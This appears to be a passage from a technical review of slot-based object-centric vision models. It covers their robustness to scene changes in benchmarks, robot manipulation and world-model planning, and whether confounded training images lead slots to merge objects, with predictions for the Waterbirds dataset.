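How precisely a person can restrict what the program uses depends on how it combines the object descriptions. The most accurate variant on COCOLogic adds them up, which brings back the binding problem, so a person could forbid the use of grey in general but not the use of one object's colour. Keeping a separate list for each object avoids this but is less accurate, scoring 66.3% instead of 68.8% with three objects per image.

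## Slots when the scene changes or the training images are confounded

Slots can fail when a trained model is given scenes that look different from its training images, or when things always appear together in those images, so that the model never learns to separate them. Several studies have tested the first problem and found that slots work well under some changes and badly under others. The second problem bears more directly on spurious correlations, but researchers have hardly tested it.

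### Changing one object or the whole scene

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) presented the first systematic study of how slot models handle scene changes. They trained slot attention and three other object-centric models (MONet, GENESIS and SPACE) ten times on each of five synthetic datasets. For comparison, they trained two variational autoencoders, which compress the whole image into a single vector, five times on each dataset, for a total of 250 models.

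All of them learned from unaltered images. The researchers then changed the test images in six ways, three of which affect one object and three the whole scene:

| Change | What it consists of | Effect on FG-ARI |
|---|---|---|
| New colour | Random shift in one object's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Usually none |
| New texture | One object in the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave* | Moderate drop in some cases |
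| New shape | A triangle among the usual ellipses, squares and hearts | Usually none |
| Occlusion | A grey square over 16% of the image | Slight drop |
| More objects | CLEVR scenes with more than the six objects seen in training | Slight drop |
| Crop | The central 44% of the image, enlarged to full size | Often a large drop |

One exception to the first row was slot attention itself, whose segmentation suffered when an object in Tetrominoes changed colour.

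Dittadi and colleagues also tested whether small networks could still predict the objects' properties from the slots. They trained these networks on the slots from 10,000 images and tested them on 2,000 new ones. When one object changed, the networks predicted the other objects' properties about as well as before. This is good evidence that, in simple scenes, a slot depends mostly on its own object.

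Accuracy often fell sharply for the changed object. The networks did not have to predict the colour of an object with a new colour or texture, so the errors were in its other properties, such as shape and position. A new colour can therefore corrupt a slot's encoding of shape, as one would expect if the slot mixes the two. Retraining the networks on slots from changed images did not clearly improve accuracy, so the slots themselves had evidently become less informative.

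Changing the whole scene reduced accuracy about as much as changing one object reduced accuracy for that object, and retraining recovered only a little of the loss. Dittadi (2022), in the thesis *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, points out that the two kinds of change are not clearly distinct. Cropping, for example, enlarges every object, moves their centres farther apart and pushes some partly out of view.

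The study does not establish that slots are more robust than a single vector. The autoencoders showed a similar pattern, but their accuracy was often too close to guessing for a firm conclusion. They did surprisingly well at reconstructing larger scenes. Dittadi notes that autoencoders trained on scenes of at most six objects could reconstruct larger ones with the right number of objects, though some objects had the wrong colour, size or shape.

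None of the six changes replaced the background, the change that matters most for a picture of a bird on a lake. FG-ARI also ignores background pixels, so it would not have captured much of the damage.

### Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

Chapin and colleagues tested slots on more realistic images in the robotics study that proposed the structural bottleneck hypothesis. They trained policies (networks that choose a robot's next movement from camera images) to imitate demonstrations. Each policy used a different frozen encoder. They then added distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) or changed the textures or lighting.

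The most useful comparison is between DINOv2's 196 patch vectors and ten slots computed from the same encoder. One slot model learned from COCO photographs and another from videos of robots. The table also includes Theia, an encoder that combines what several large vision models have learned. It gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded in MetaWorld, a simulator of tabletop tasks, and on a real robot arm:

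| Encoder | Simulated distractors | Simulated textures | Simulated lighting | Real distractors | Real textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense | 39 | 27 | 52 | 6 | 8 |
| Theia, dense | 65 | 28 | 48 | 6 | 8 |
| Slots, COCO | 21 | 48 | 71 | 27 | 29 |
| Slots, robot videos | 46 | 36 | 65 | 37 | 44 |

Slots clearly helped with new textures and lighting, but with simulated distractors the COCO slots did much worse than the dense features they came from. This counts against the hypothesis, because slots are supposed to be good at separating relevant objects from irrelevant ones. The model trained with robot videos scored higher than DINOv2 with distractors, but its results varied by 14 points, twice its lead.

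Slots did better on both real-robot tests. Each figure comes from 48 attempts, so 27% against 6% means about 13 successes to three. The COCO slots also did considerably better than DINOv2 when nothing had changed, succeeding in 48% of attempts, so some of their lead under changed conditions comes from a better policy overall.

The simulated distractors did so much harm because there were too few slots, so features of the extra objects ended up in the slots for the gripper or the target. To check this, Chapin and colleagues varied the number of slots in the robot-video model and trained a new policy for each number. With four slots, the policy succeeded only 34% of the time when distractors were present. With 20, it succeeded 60% of the time with distractors and about 61% without them. Success without distractors was higher with ten slots (76%), probably because the model with 20 slots split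 relevant objects into parts.

A related system adds a way to tell the slots what to look for. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2026), in *STORM*, start each slot from the name of an object in the robot's instructions. This supplies some of the information that foreground selection needs. The table shows success rates, in percent, in MetaWorld:

| Encoder | Usual scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
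| DINOv2, dense | 73.8 | 39.6 |
| DINOSAUR slots | 73.2 | 46.0 |
| STORM slots | 74.8 | 52.3 |
| Named slots, trained only on the robot task | 69.0 | 32.5 |

The first three encoders did almost equally well in the usual scenes, so their differences in changed scenes are a fairly good measure of robustness. In changed scenes, ordinary slots scored 6.4 points higher than dense features, and STORM scored 12.7 points higher. Part of this improvement came from giving the policy the centre of each slot's mask. Without such position information, STORM's success in changed scenes was 45.5%.

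In the last row, slots that learned only from the robot demonstrations were less robust than dense features, so the advantage in changed scenes depended on what the slots had learned from other images. The researchers attribute the lower robustness to the difficulty of learning to divide scenes and control a robot at the same time from limited data.

These experiments test how well a model tolerates unfamiliar conditions, which is not quite the same as how well it resists shortcuts. If the table looks the same in every demonstration, its appearance can't indicate which movement is right. A policy may still fail when the table changes, because the new texture disturbs its inputs. A test for shortcuts would use, say, a blue table in the demonstrations whenever the robot should move left and a red one whenever it should move right, then swap the colours for testing.

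### Planning with slots

A world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, can also be built on slots. A planner uses the predictions to compare possible actions before a robot takes one. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compares three world models. The first predicts slots that the video model SlotContrast computes from DINOv3 features. The second, DINO-WM, predicts DINOv2's dense features. The third, LeWM, learns a single-vector description of the scene from scratch.

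In PushT, one of the two test tasks, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. In training, the disc was always blue, the block grey and the background white. The researchers then changed one colour, size or shape at a time, or added an object. In the second task, a simulated arm moves a cube, and the changes included a different floor colour, different lighting and a camera turned by five degrees.

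When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour was hard for all three models, and all of them failed when an object changed shape, because shape also affects how an object moves when pushed. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM, which uses dense features, did about equally well and stayed close to their usual success rates. When the background colour or camera angle changed, LeWM's success rate fell almost to 48%, the rate that random actions achieve in that task.

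The researchers attribute most of the robustness to pretrained features, which seems the fairest reading. Slots gave some added benefit in PushT but no clear benefit in the cube task. Even the PushT advantage may not come from slots, since the slot model used DINOv3 while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports its own PushT test of the two models without slots, LeWM and DINO-WM. Recolouring the disc cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 12.0%, but DINO-WM's only from 20.0% to 18.0%. Recolouring the background cut LeWM's to 6.0% and DINO-WM's to 10.0%. DINO-WM started from a lower success rate and so had less room to fall, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that frozen features tolerate new object colours better than new backgrounds.

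Better slots went with better planning. Nazirjonov and colleagues saved the SlotContrast model at several points during its training and built a world model on each version. In PushT, planning success rose with FG-ARI (a correlation of 0.96) and levelled off once the slots were good. Later versions had also trained for longer, so they may have improved in other ways too. With the best slots, success in unchanged scenes was 84.7%. Clean slots were sufficient for good planning here but not necessary, since an older model with badly separated slots reached 85.3% when it was given information about the disc's own state and trained to predict slots that had been hidden from it.

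### When two things count as one object

In the cube task, SlotContrast put the robot arm and its shadow in the same slot. A person would call this a mistake, but the training objective mainly rewards accurate reconstruction and contains no definition of an object. If the shadow always follows the arm, a slot that describes the arm already contains most of what the decoder needs to draw the shadow.

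Slots can also leave out things that never change. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents a world model in which the slots describe what varies, and one additional vector, the same for every image, describes the rest. The researchers expect this vector to hold the layout of the surroundings and the agent's own body, so the model would treat a body that looks the same in every frame as part of the background.

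A small calculation shows how the reward for separating two objects depends on how often they part ways. Suppose a cube and a sphere each have 100 equally common states, where a state includes colour, size and position. In training, each state of the cube has a usual partner among the states of the sphere. One slot stores only the cube's state, and the decoder draws the sphere in its usual state. Let $\lambda$ be the share of images in which the sphere is in some other state, and $E$ the average error from drawing it wrongly. Sharing a slot in this way then adds

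$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \lambda E$$

to the average loss. If the two objects are independent, the guess is wrong 99% of the time and the added loss is $0.99E$. If they match in 95% of images, it is $0.05E$, about a twentieth as much. If they always match, it is zero, and the model can use the spare slot to describe something else in more detail.

Slot attention won't necessarily put a sphere and a cube in one slot just because they always appear in the same picture. If the sphere moves and changes colour independently of the cube, a shared slot has to store both states. A large slot may have room for this, but if each object has 100 possible states, the decoder has to learn 10,000 combinations instead of learning each object's states separately.

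The theorem of Brady and colleagues leads to the same conclusion about objects that always match. If one ball's properties always determine another's, the pair can vary in only as many independent ways as one ball, like the two halves of a single ball. By their definition, the pair is one object, so one slot is correct. When the link is strong but imperfect and every combination can occur, the theorem still separates the balls, but it assumes perfect training. The calculation above suggests that rare exceptions would give a real model little training signal for learning the separation.

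### What this predicts for Waterbirds

Confounding between classes and backgrounds should affect slots much less than a fixed link between two objects would. In Waterbirds, bird class and background type each have two values, so knowing one reveals at most one bit about the other, even in the 100% version. Nothing links a particular bird's outline or pose to a particular shore's shape. A slot that stored both would need nearly as much room as two separate slots, so merging them has almost no added advantage under the reconstruction loss.

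If this is right, slots trained on fully confounded Waterbirds images could separate birds from water about as well as slots trained on balanced images. The classifier could still learn the spurious correlation, because both the bird slot and the water slot would predict the training labels.

A slot may not separate two properties of the same object if they always occur together in training. If every training cube is grey, for example, one number can represent both "cube" and "grey", and the reconstruction is just as accurate as with two. What the slot would then contain for a red cube depends on how the network generalizes. It might correctly describe a red cube, or it might describe a grey cube or some other red shape. Dittadi and colleagues found that their models had trouble with recoloured objects even though colours and shapes had varied freely in training, which suggests that errors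 of this kind are likely.

### The evidence so far

The 2022 study by Dittadi and colleagues could not test these predictions because, as they acknowledge, the properties of each object in their datasets were independent of one another and of the properties of other objects. The slot-based model tested on CLEVR-Hans also learned its slots from scenes without the misleading link. No published experiment appears to have trained slots on scenes with deliberately linked objects, varied the strength of the link, and then tested the slots on scenes without it.

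There is some evidence that the training images influence how slot attention divides a scene. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) applied slot attention to pairs of frames from videos of moving objects. When little changed between the frames, the slots followed objects. When objects moved far or several new ones appeared, the slots settled on fixed regions of the image. The paper suggests that the difficulty came from the number of new objects, so the result is evidence about the influence of data in general, not about spurious correlations.

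Kapl and colleagues ran the closest test for linked properties, training a separate slot model for each of their training sets. On CLEVRTex, performance fell from the easiest set to the hardest, where shape and size often predicted the material, but it fell only about four points more with slots than with the objects' true properties. This suggests that the hardest set did little damage to the slots themselves, although the comparison is rough.

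Work on models that use a single vector gives more reason for concern. Dittadi cites theory and experiments indicating that models meant to separate properties may struggle when those properties are correlated. Weak supervision, here pairs of images that differ in only some properties, may solve the problem. The thesis's own experiments used images of a robot finger and a cube with some correlated properties. Many models with this supervision separated the properties almost perfectly, and none without it did. Unsupervised models often fail at this even when properties are independent, so the correlations may not have caused the failures.

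A frozen encoder probably offers some protection, because it learned its features from millions of other images, in which cubes and spheres, or birds and lakes, also appear separately. When Joy and colleagues removed the learned parts of slot attention, masks on photographs hardly changed, so training only the slot module on confounded images may do little to distort the masks. The effect on the content of the slot vectors is less certain. STORM's experiment with slots trained only on robot scenes shows that a frozen encoder is not always enough.

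The most direct evidence from photographs comes from CoBalT. Arefin and colleagues trained its slots on the usual Waterbirds images and still obtained separate concepts for water, trees and parts of birds. This fits the prediction that a correlation between classes and backgrounds does little to make slots merge objects with their backgrounds. However, CoBalT started from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and its slots were trained to match across different crops of an image rather than to reconstruct it.
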